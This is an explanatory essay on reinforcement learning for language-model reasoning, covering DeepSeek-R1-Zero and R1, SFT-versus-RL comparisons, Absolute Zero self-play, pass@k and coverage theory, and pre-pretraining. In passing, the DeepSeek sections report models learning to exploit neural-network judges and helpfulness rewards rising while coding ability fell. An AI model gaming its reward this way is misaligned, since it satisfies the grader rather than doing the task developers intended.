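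An agent could practice among live people instead of learning from recordings, but this would be slow and, on the road, dangerous. The policy that used 30 minutes of human driving also needed 63 years of simulated driving, and it began by moving almost at random. It would be more realistic to learn the basic skills in simulation and then adjust to people through limited supervised practice. An agent that had practiced with many conventions might need very little of this practice, since it could watch a few cars pass and drive on the same side. Similar methods, which prepare agents for unfamiliar partners without human data, have had some success in simplified settings. As of 2022, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, none had matched people in a large cooperative environment.

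## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning learned without worked examples

Every large language model learns from human text, so no experiment on one can copy AlphaGo Zero's start from random weights. Researchers can still test whether a model already trained on human text also needs worked examples of reasoning before RL can improve it. Developers had usually supplied such examples through SFT. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without them, and DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with them.

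### The starting model and the reward

The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, but R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights already trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The team credits this text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions. RL could then reinforce the good ones. R1-Zero therefore skipped SFT but still relied on human data, because a network with random weights would almost never have produced a right answer to reinforce.

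The base model had probably seen some worked solutions by other AI systems too. DeepSeek did not deliberately include them, but it found that some web pages in the training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

For RL, the team collected questions that a program could grade: mathematics problems with a known answer, programming tasks with tests, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. They left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. In a short instruction, they told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. The model earned one reward for a correct result and another for using the markers. The content of the reasoning affected the reward only through the answer it led to. The team avoided using a neural network as a judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long RL runs.

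### Comparing answers within a group

The RL method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is the one the first section described in outline. For each question it works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, r.
3. Each answer receives an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation come from the 16 rewards.
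4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and, for simplicity, only correctness counts toward the reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58.

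| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push, while a question that the model always or never answers correctly has no effect.

Older methods compare each result with a prediction from a second network, similar to AlphaGo's value network. Guo and colleagues argue that such predictions are hard to make for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it wrote near the start. Using the group average instead removes the need for a second network, which would have been about as large as the model itself.

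GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which DeepSeek kept very weak. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero, whereas AlphaStar's reference stayed fixed. The penalty therefore slowed the model's movement away from its starting point but didn't limit how far it could eventually go.

### Higher scores and longer answers

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the team took the most common of several answers to each question, the score reached 86.7%, well above the average competitor's score.

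Most of the improvement came on harder problems. On a standard set of mathematics questions, accuracy at the easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95%, while accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole training run. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high school olympiad, which took place after the cutoff for the base model's training text, so memorized solutions are unlikely to explain that score.

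The RL stage took 198 hours on 512 GPUs. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost about $202,000, excluding pretraining.

The model's answers also grew to thousands of tokens. The reward didn't depend on length, so longer answers presumably became more common because they were right more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one example, an intermediate version of R1-Zero stopped halfway through an equation, wrote that it had reached "an aha moment", and went back over its steps.

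The team describes this behavior as emerging from RL, but they also contributed to it by doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both scores and answer length jumped. People also write "wait" when they notice a mistake, so RL may have amplified a habit the base model learned from its training text rather than created a new one. The next section looks at evidence on what the base model contributes.

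### The case for skipping human solutions

Guo and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out SFT. First, human solutions are often poor examples of how to reach an answer. A textbook solution usually shows the route that worked and omits the dead ends, checks and changes of plan, so a model that copies it gets little practice at recovering from mistakes. Second, copying people may cap a system's performance, a concern Silver and colleagues raised about Go.

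R1-Zero's results show that a strong base model can learn to reason at this level without worked examples chosen for the purpose, but not that human solutions would have made it worse. Testing this would mean training one copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base on human-written solutions, then applying the same RL to that copy and to an unmodified one. The paper's main results don't include this comparison.

### Mixed languages and the return of examples

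R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer, probably because those were the main languages of the base model's training text. This is a problem of conventions, like those in the previous section, because a reward for right answers doesn't favor the reader's language. The reinforcement learning also used only problems with checkable results, so R1-Zero was much weaker at writing and at general questions.

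To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages:

1. The team collected several thousand examples of reasoning and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on them. They call this a cold start.
2. They applied RL as before, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
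4. They ran a second round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by neural networks.

The final round of training used the judges only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. In longer runs, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

R1-Zero generated the cold-start examples, and a program kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, an earlier DeepSeek model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. The examples therefore combined human style with reasoning that came from RL rather than from human solutions.

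The table shows the model's results at each of these stages. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, Codeforces is a programming contest site with an Elo-like rating, and IFEval measures how well a model follows formatting instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
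| R1 after the cold start | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| R1 after the first RL stage | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| R1, final | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

A few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before any RL. A model can therefore quickly copy a skill that another model needed millions of attempts to develop. R1's RL stages also took only about 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, but this was possible only because R1-Zero had already done the exploration.

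The cold start's effect on final performance is less clear. R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero in programming and in following instructions, about the same on the AIME, and lower on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. But the two models differed in many ways besides the cold start. R1 learned from 800,000 further examples, and during its first RL stage its answers were limited to half the length allowed for R1-Zero late in training. The language reward may also have lowered R1's scores a little. When the team tested that reward on a smaller model, mathematics scores held steady and programming scores fell slightly.

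### Does SFT before RL raise the final level?

Later studies have compared RL with and without SFT more directly, and their results seem to conflict.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found a case in which RL barely worked without SFT. They studied Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on tasks that included a card game in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. With RL alone, training hardly converged, because the model followed instructions so poorly that almost all of its answers got low scores. Part of the difficulty was the required format. Very early in one SFT run, about 80% of the model's steps broke the format rules and it solved no test problems. Slightly later, format errors had fallen to 1% and it solved 10% of the test problems.

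RL alone did better when the same researchers tried it on ordinary mathematics, but the gains were small. After 400 training steps, Qwen-2.5-7B's score had risen from 12.1% to 13.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 7.7% to 12.3% on the 2025 AIME. Its score on GPQA had fallen from 33.9% to 15.2%.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes an agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that answers questions by searching Wikipedia and recording facts before it replies. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 600 of the model's own successful attempts made training steadier but didn't improve the score, which is the percentage of exactly correct answers averaged over seven sets of questions.

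| Training | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| No additional SFT | 34.9% | 51.2% |
| SFT on 600 examples | 32.3% | 49.5% |

The researchers call the final results comparable, though the version without SFT finished slightly ahead. However, that version sometimes collapsed during RL and began to produce garbled commands that the search system couldn't run, which never happened to the version that started with SFT. The examples seem to have taught the model the command format well enough that RL didn't disrupt it.

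*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for copying expert solutions. The agent, based on Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, and a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, served as the expert. The team compared three starting points, each followed by 300 steps of GRPO.

| Starting point | Success before RL | Success on new tasks after RL |
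|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 47.8% | Baseline |
| SFT on the expert's solutions | 53.3% | About the same as the baseline |
| SFT on the expert's critiques | 60.3% | About 5 points higher |

The model that had copied the expert earned higher rewards than the unmodified model on the training tasks, but not on new ones. SFT and RL used the same training tasks, so Zeng and colleagues suspect that the model picked up habits specific to those tasks during SFT, which RL then strengthened.

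For the critiques, the model first attempted the tasks. The expert then explained what was wrong with each bad step and what the model should have done, and the model learned to reproduce both. Training from this start was also faster, matching the unmodified model's best result after about 60 steps. SFT could therefore improve the final result, depending on what the examples taught. The comparison covers only one model and one set of tasks, so it is suggestive at most.

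Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) examined the choice of examples on a much larger scale in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, training hundreds of models over more than a million GPU-hours. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on mathematics solutions, then applied reinforcement learning (RL) with GRPO. They compared average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after RL. Training on only the shortest solutions gave better scores before RL than training on solutions of varied length, but after RL the model trained on varied solutions was clearly ahead.

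Similarly, training on the same examples eight times produced higher scores before RL than training on them twice, but lower ones afterward. Across experiments with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. A developer who picks the highest-scoring model after SFT may therefore pick the wrong one for RL.

The value of SFT also depended on the model. Mistral's final performance rose with more SFT examples. With Qwen3-4B-Base, more examples greatly improved the score before RL but left the final score unchanged, and repeating the examples lowered it.

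### How often the starting model succeeds

Much of this disagreement makes sense if we ask how often each model succeeded before RL began. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If each answer is right with probability p, the share of such groups is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

| Chance that an answer is right | Groups of 16 that RL can learn from |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
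| 1% | 15% |
| 15% | 93% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 15% |

SFT helps a great deal if it raises a model's success rate from one in a thousand to 15%, because RL can then learn from nearly every group instead of one in 60. Raising the rate from 15% to 50% adds very few groups that RL can learn from. The card-game model that needed SFT was near the top of the table. DeepSeek-V3-Base began at 15.6% on the AIME, the search agent at 34.9% and the customer-service agent at 47.8%, so all three could start learning without further examples. Qwen3 may have gained nothing from SFT for the same reason.

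Average success can be misleading, however. A model that always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest gives RL nothing to learn from. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has the same average, but more than 99% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. This may explain why varied examples worked better for Mistral than short ones. Short solutions are easy to copy and can make a model more reliable on problems it could nearly solve already, while varied ones may help it occasionally solve harder problems. Kang and colleagues found evidence for this view. Pass@k with a large k, which counts the problems a model solves at least occasionally, predicted the result of RL much better than the ordinary score did.

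SFT can help a model that almost never succeeds because it doesn't have to wait for a success. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, express this by writing SFT as a special case of RL. The SFT update is the same as an RL update in which the demonstrated answer y* earns a reward of

1 / π(y* | x)

and every other answer earns zero. If the model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 0.001, RL would come across it about once in a thousand tries. In the SFT update, that answer counts a thousand times as much, which exactly makes up for its rarity.

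The same formula shows how SFT can do harm, because SFT also gives zero reward to correct answers that differ from the example. In the card game, a player holding 10, 3, 6 and 1 can write 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 or 10 × 3 − 6 × 1. If the examples contain only the first, SFT makes the second less likely, whereas RL rewards both.

Jin and colleagues measured the harm from too much SFT by changing a rule. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The researchers then began RL from many points in the SFT run. With Llama, RL improved performance under the new rule only if the model could solve roughly 40% to 80% of the original problems when RL began.

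With Qwen, the best starting points were somewhat lower. Two versions scored 14.1% under the new rule before RL. After RL, the one that had solved 47% of the original problems rose to 19.7%, while the one that had solved 61% fell to 7.7%. RL still improved the second version on the original problems, so the extra SFT had made it less adaptable without stopping it from learning. RL also rarely raised the score under the new rule above what the model had reached early in SFT, before it became too specialized.

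The success rate therefore explains fairly well whether RL can start, but it doesn't fully explain the final result. For instance, it doesn't explain the search agent's collapses, or why the customer-service agent finished higher after learning from critiques, given that the unmodified model already succeeded often enough to learn.

### Who wrote the examples

These studies compare more imitation with less, but they don't compare human data with none, because the imitated examples often came from AI models. Jiang and colleagues report that larger models typically generate the reasoning examples used to train smaller ones. Kang and colleagues say the solutions used in SFT come from leading AI models. Gemma wrote the expert solutions for the customer-service agent, the search agent imitated its own successful attempts, and most of the reasoning in R1's cold-start data came from R1-Zero.

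If examples from a stronger model help, that doesn't show that a model needs human solutions, because the stronger model may have learned what it demonstrates through RL. If the examples hurt performance, this may be because they are repetitive or poorly matched to the learner, and human solutions might not have those faults.

Several of the starting models, including Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already gone through SFT at the companies that made them, so for these models the comparison is between some SFT and more SFT.

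## Absolute Zero: self-play on top of a model trained on human text

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without worked examples, but people still supplied its problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed those too in *Absolute Zero*. Their model writes its own programming tasks, solves them and learns from the results. They call this "zero data" because the model sees no human problems, answers or solutions after pretraining.

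### One model in two roles

Every task in their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, consists of a short Python program, an input and the output that the program returns. Hiding a different part produces each of three kinds of task. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1, so that 5 becomes 11:

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the 5, and must predict the 11.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 11, and must find an input that gives this output.
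- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program. Some pairs stay hidden, so a program that merely lists the visible answers will fail.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a few earlier tasks and writes a new, different one.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise Python's output becomes the correct answer.
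3. The same model tries to solve the task several times, and Python checks each attempt.
4. RL updates the model for both roles, as proposer and as solver.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer, with a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the proposer gets a reward of 0.875. If seven succeed, it gets 0.125, and if all or none succeed, it gets nothing. The proposer does best with tasks that the solver can only just solve. As the solver improves, old tasks become too easy to bring much reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones. In Go, an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner has a similar effect.

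Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program, which returns its input unchanged. They say the model could have started without it.

### Scores with and without human problems

The team tested the models on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. The table compares RL on self-written tasks with RL on problem sets that other groups had collected. Both starting models come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the Coder version had received extra training on code.

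| Starting model | Problems used for RL | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No RL | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 collected mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-written | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | No RL | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 collected programming problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
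| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-written | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero's main result is an overall average of 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model of this size trained by "zero" RL. But the first model started from the Coder version of Qwen2.5-7B and the second from the plain version. Self-written tasks gave the better result from the Coder version, but collected mathematics problems did from the plain one. The margins are also small. The two AIME tests have 30 questions each, and each model answered them once, so one more right answer adds about 0.3 points to the overall average.

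The results show that a model can improve at this stage about as much without any human-written problems as with them, but they don't show that human-written problems hold a model back.

### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero requires a pretrained language model. Before the model proposed its first task, it had already learned Python, English and a lot of mathematics from human text. One of the programs it wrote calculated the area of a triangle with Heron's formula, which it must have learned in pretraining.

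The gains in mathematics are also easier to explain this way. The Coder version gained 15.2 points in mathematics from practice on Python tasks alone. Predicting what programs return is unlikely to teach a model much geometry or number theory, but it may teach it to work carefully through many steps and so make better use of mathematics it has already learned. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.7, almost the same as the plain model after self-play, so a different kind of further training could bring out similar performance from the same base model.

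Results varied greatly with the starting model.

| Starting model | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

Llama gained little from self-play and only 4.5 points from RL on human problems, so its weak start seems to have limited both gains. The last two models started with nearly the same average score, but the larger one gained 3 points more, so the average before training evidently doesn't capture everything about a base model that affects how much it improves.

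The base model was also a capable proposer from the start. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role, Qwen2.5-7B's average score was only 1.4 points lower than when they trained both roles.

Other experiments suggest even more strongly that some of the improvement was already latent in the base model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) describes one study in which RL on a single problem worked about as well as RL on 7,500, and another in which some models got better at mathematics even with spurious rewards. A reward that carries no information about correctness can't teach a model mathematics, so in those cases RL must have been activating something the model had learned in pretraining.

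### Giving the base model more attempts

RL could improve a model by teaching it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Absolute Zero*, tried to distinguish these effects by letting models attempt each problem many times.

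If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model's chance p of solving a problem on a single attempt (pass@1) is 2%, its chance of solving it at least once is 28% in 16 attempts (pass@16) and 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%, in 256 attempts (pass@256). If RL raises p to 80%, pass@1 rises by 78 points, but pass@256 rises by less than 1 point.

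RL can even lower pass@256. For example, it might make the model good at one problem but cause it to abandon the approach that sometimes solved another.

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After RL | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

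| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL almost tripled the model's success rate on new problems, but the share it could solve at all fell by about 5 points. Base models also caught up with RL-trained ones, and usually passed them, in tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with several model families. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems when given many attempts. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

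Lucky guesses could explain some of this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found a valid solution for five of six problems. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

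By contrast, a model fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was given, so it had apparently learned to solve new problems. But much of R1's reasoning came from RL, so this isn't evidence that human examples help.

Yue and colleagues call the pretrained model's tendencies a "double-edged sword". RL would have almost no chance of getting started without them, but they also mean that nearly all the attempts RL can reward resemble what the model would have written anyway. Unusual attempts are mostly nonsense, so RL penalizes them. Pretraining on human text could therefore be necessary at the start of RL but limiting later on.

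The word "sharpening" can make the effect of RL sound smaller than it is. Making a model reliable at each part of a task can enable it to complete the whole task, as in the first section's 20-step example. A Go network with random weights gives every legal move some probability, so strictly speaking, AlphaGo Zero's training only sharpened what was already there. It matters more whether a model could find a solution in a realistic number of attempts than whether it gives that solution some probability.

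### Longer runs and harder tasks

Pass@256 fell throughout Yue and colleagues' training run, so more of the same training might have lowered it further. This weakens the objection that they stopped too early, although their 450 steps used about 460,000 answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

Long runs also cause problems. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, simply extending a run sharply lowered programming scores. In other cases, progress stalled as the model suddenly moved away from the reference model used in its KL penalty. The team restored progress by replacing the reference with the current model and clearing the optimizer's memory of past updates. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that under a basic RL method, even from a good start, the probability of the best answers can shrink until learning becomes exponentially slow,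 with or without a KL penalty. Longer training is therefore likely to help only if it keeps rare but good answers from disappearing.

A second reply is that common mathematics tests may leave RL little to add. Nobody outside the companies that train large models knows exactly what those models have already seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by generating all the training data themselves. They pretrained small models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

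On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points when the models practiced on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. It improved even on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or far too hard.

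In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often pretraining included a second type of story, such as one about a school instead of a zoo. These examples needed only two operations. When they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to the new setting. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems of 20 operations.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested whether measurements of a base model can predict what RL will achieve. The problems used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 41872 becomes 18724, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 41872 becomes 71872. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including both kinds, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

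| Training before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

In the second row, the model could do each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so RL had nothing to reward. A hundred examples were enough to change that. RL then raised pass@64 by 30 points, which is more than sharpening in Yue and colleagues' sense.

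Gemma-3-1B had also solved none of the test problems after learning the operations separately, but RL raised its pass@1 to 48%. Qu found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma could occasionally solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems. The test before RL had missed these few successes, which were apparently enough to start learning. Qu also cautions that measuring the separate skills has not yet been shown to improve predictions beyond counting complete solutions.

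In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch and applied RL to copies saved along the way. RL worked even on copies from very early in pretraining. When applied directly to the copies, it widened the range of problems the model could solve. It sharpened the model's existing abilities only when it followed SFT. This is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' finding that the range narrowed in mathematics without any SFT stage. One possible explanation is that the pretraining text of the Qwen models already contained many worked solutions, but neither group tested this.

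*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of the model's ability, has a teacher guide the model on them, and then applies RL. Because the teacher introduces the new reasoning, the result is stronger evidence for combining imitation with RL than for RL alone.

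### Coverage and the cost of exploring

These findings are easier to understand together if we consider coverage, the probability that the base model produces a good answer. On average, the model needs about 50 attempts to produce a good answer if 2% of its answers are good, and a million if only one in a million is.

According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper, coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed. The paper also shows that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage as a by-product. This is partly because it steeply penalizes a model for giving a very low probability to something a person wrote, which leads the model to keep many kinds of answer possible.

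*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the idea by changing coverage directly. On one AIME problem, RL brought a model to about 85% when the researchers had first trained it on the correct derivation, but the model stalled near 10% without that training. In another experiment, models had to produce a particular quotation, and those that initially gave it almost no probability never learned it.

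A cleverer way of exploring might make up for poor coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examined this possibility mathematically. They measure poor coverage by

C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x),

where π* is the best policy and π_base is the base model. If the best policy gives a certain proof a probability of 50% and the base model gives it 0.001%, C is at least 50,000.

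Their analysis measures both how many answers someone must grade and how many the model must generate in order to learn. Good exploration can keep the number of graded answers low even when coverage is poor, because the learner can choose which answers are worth grading. But in the worst case, any method that grades only a small share of all possible answers must generate a number of answers that grows in proportion to C, up to a limit set by the drift penalty described below.

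The proof assumes there is one good answer, which the learner doesn't know. The learner can sample from the base model until the answer turns up, which takes about C tries. It can instead adjust the model to try to make the answer more likely, but there are exponentially many possible directions and no information about which is right.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Training can adjust the model only in a limited way, similar to changing the last layer of a network and freezing the rest.
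- Some setting of those adjustable weights gives the best policy.
- The learner can obtain answers only by sampling from the base model or an adjusted version of it. It can't get them from a teacher or a separate search program.
- The aim is to earn reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the base model, so "best" means best after subtracting that penalty.

Real training can break any of these assumptions. It usually changes every weight, and AlphaGo Zero found good moves by searching ahead. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that language models need human text. It also doesn't require coverage to come from human text, and other data could in principle provide it.

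Foster and colleagues also show that, under a further assumption, a learner that can explore from partly finished answers needs good coverage only of each next token, instead of the whole answer. Salimans and Chen's Atari agent gained a similar advantage by starting near the end of a recording.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the only reward comes at the end, any method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many graded answers to improve much on its base model.

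### Replacing some of the human text

If coverage can come from other data, developers might be able to replace some of the human text used in pretraining. They could first train a model on computer-generated sequences that contain patterns but no language, then continue with ordinary text. Researchers call this extra first stage pre-pretraining.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) generated such sequences from 12-by-12 grids of cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small neural network with random weights determines each cell's next state from the cell and its neighbors. Every sequence uses a new network, so the language model has to infer the rule from earlier steps to predict what comes next. Lee and colleagues hoped this would teach the model a general skill, finding patterns in context.

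They trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids, followed by 4 billion to 98 billion tokens of human-written text or code. The generated data was at most about 4% of the total, and under 0.2% in the largest run. In the main comparisons, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 4% to 6%. It also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Reasoning improved less. On school mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Lee and colleagues eventually want to pretrain only on generated data and then add a small amount of selected human text, but they didn't try this.

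A later paper, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the benefit. The researchers repeated one of these experiments and at first found a similar improvement, 5.4%. But when they changed only the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token, the model without pre-pretraining improved by 9.0%, and the advantage of the grids disappeared.

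The researchers also tested sequences of correctly nested brackets, a simple formal language, and an artificial language in which the model must look up values declared earlier. With total computation fixed, none of these taught a model to predict ordinary text better than ordinary text did. This held even with only 100 million tokens of human text, because training on the same text repeatedly worked better than using part of the computation on generated sequences. In the largest runs, generated data made up 0.5 billion of 50 billion tokens and didn't help.

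Generated data did help when it was added to normal training and human text was very scarce. Models that learned from 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a person may learn from, predicted text better if they had first trained on generated brackets or grids. With 1 billion tokens of text, the benefit was gone. The models also began to forget the generated patterns as soon as ordinary text replaced them. Mixing generated data with ordinary text throughout training prevented this, but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of ordinary text.

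Testing models on how well they predict human text favors those trained on human text. A model could learn to reason from other data and still score badly because it knew too little English. Stern and colleagues also tested knowledge, grammar and reasoning, and found that generated data gave no consistent advantage. Those tests are also in English, so they have the same limitation.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, pretrained small models without any ordinary human text. A program generated every word problem and its solution by filling in English sentence templates. RL could still extend what these models had learned to longer problems and new settings. However, the models could do only this kind of arithmetic, and before RL they had imitated 10 billion tokens of correct, step-by-step solutions. The human demonstrator was replaced by a program that could already solve the problems, which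 is possible only where someone can write such a program.

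## Chess models and robot grasping: does reinforcement learning erase the human start?

Researchers can test Dwarkesh Patel's claim that human data stops helping "at enough scale." If the claim is right, models that learn different amounts from human data and then receive the same reinforcement learning (RL) should score closer together as RL continues, and finally score the same. Recent experiments on chess and robot grasping measured scores before and after RL, although none included a run from scratch.

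### What washing out would look like

Let S_A(C) be the score of a model that began with training A and then received an amount C of RL, and S_B(C) the score of an identical model that began with training B. The gap between them is

G(C) = S_A(C) − S_B(C).

If G shrinks to zero as C grows, the difference between the two starts disappears. If G levels off above zero, start A gives a lasting advantage. If G falls below zero and stays there, start A does lasting harm.

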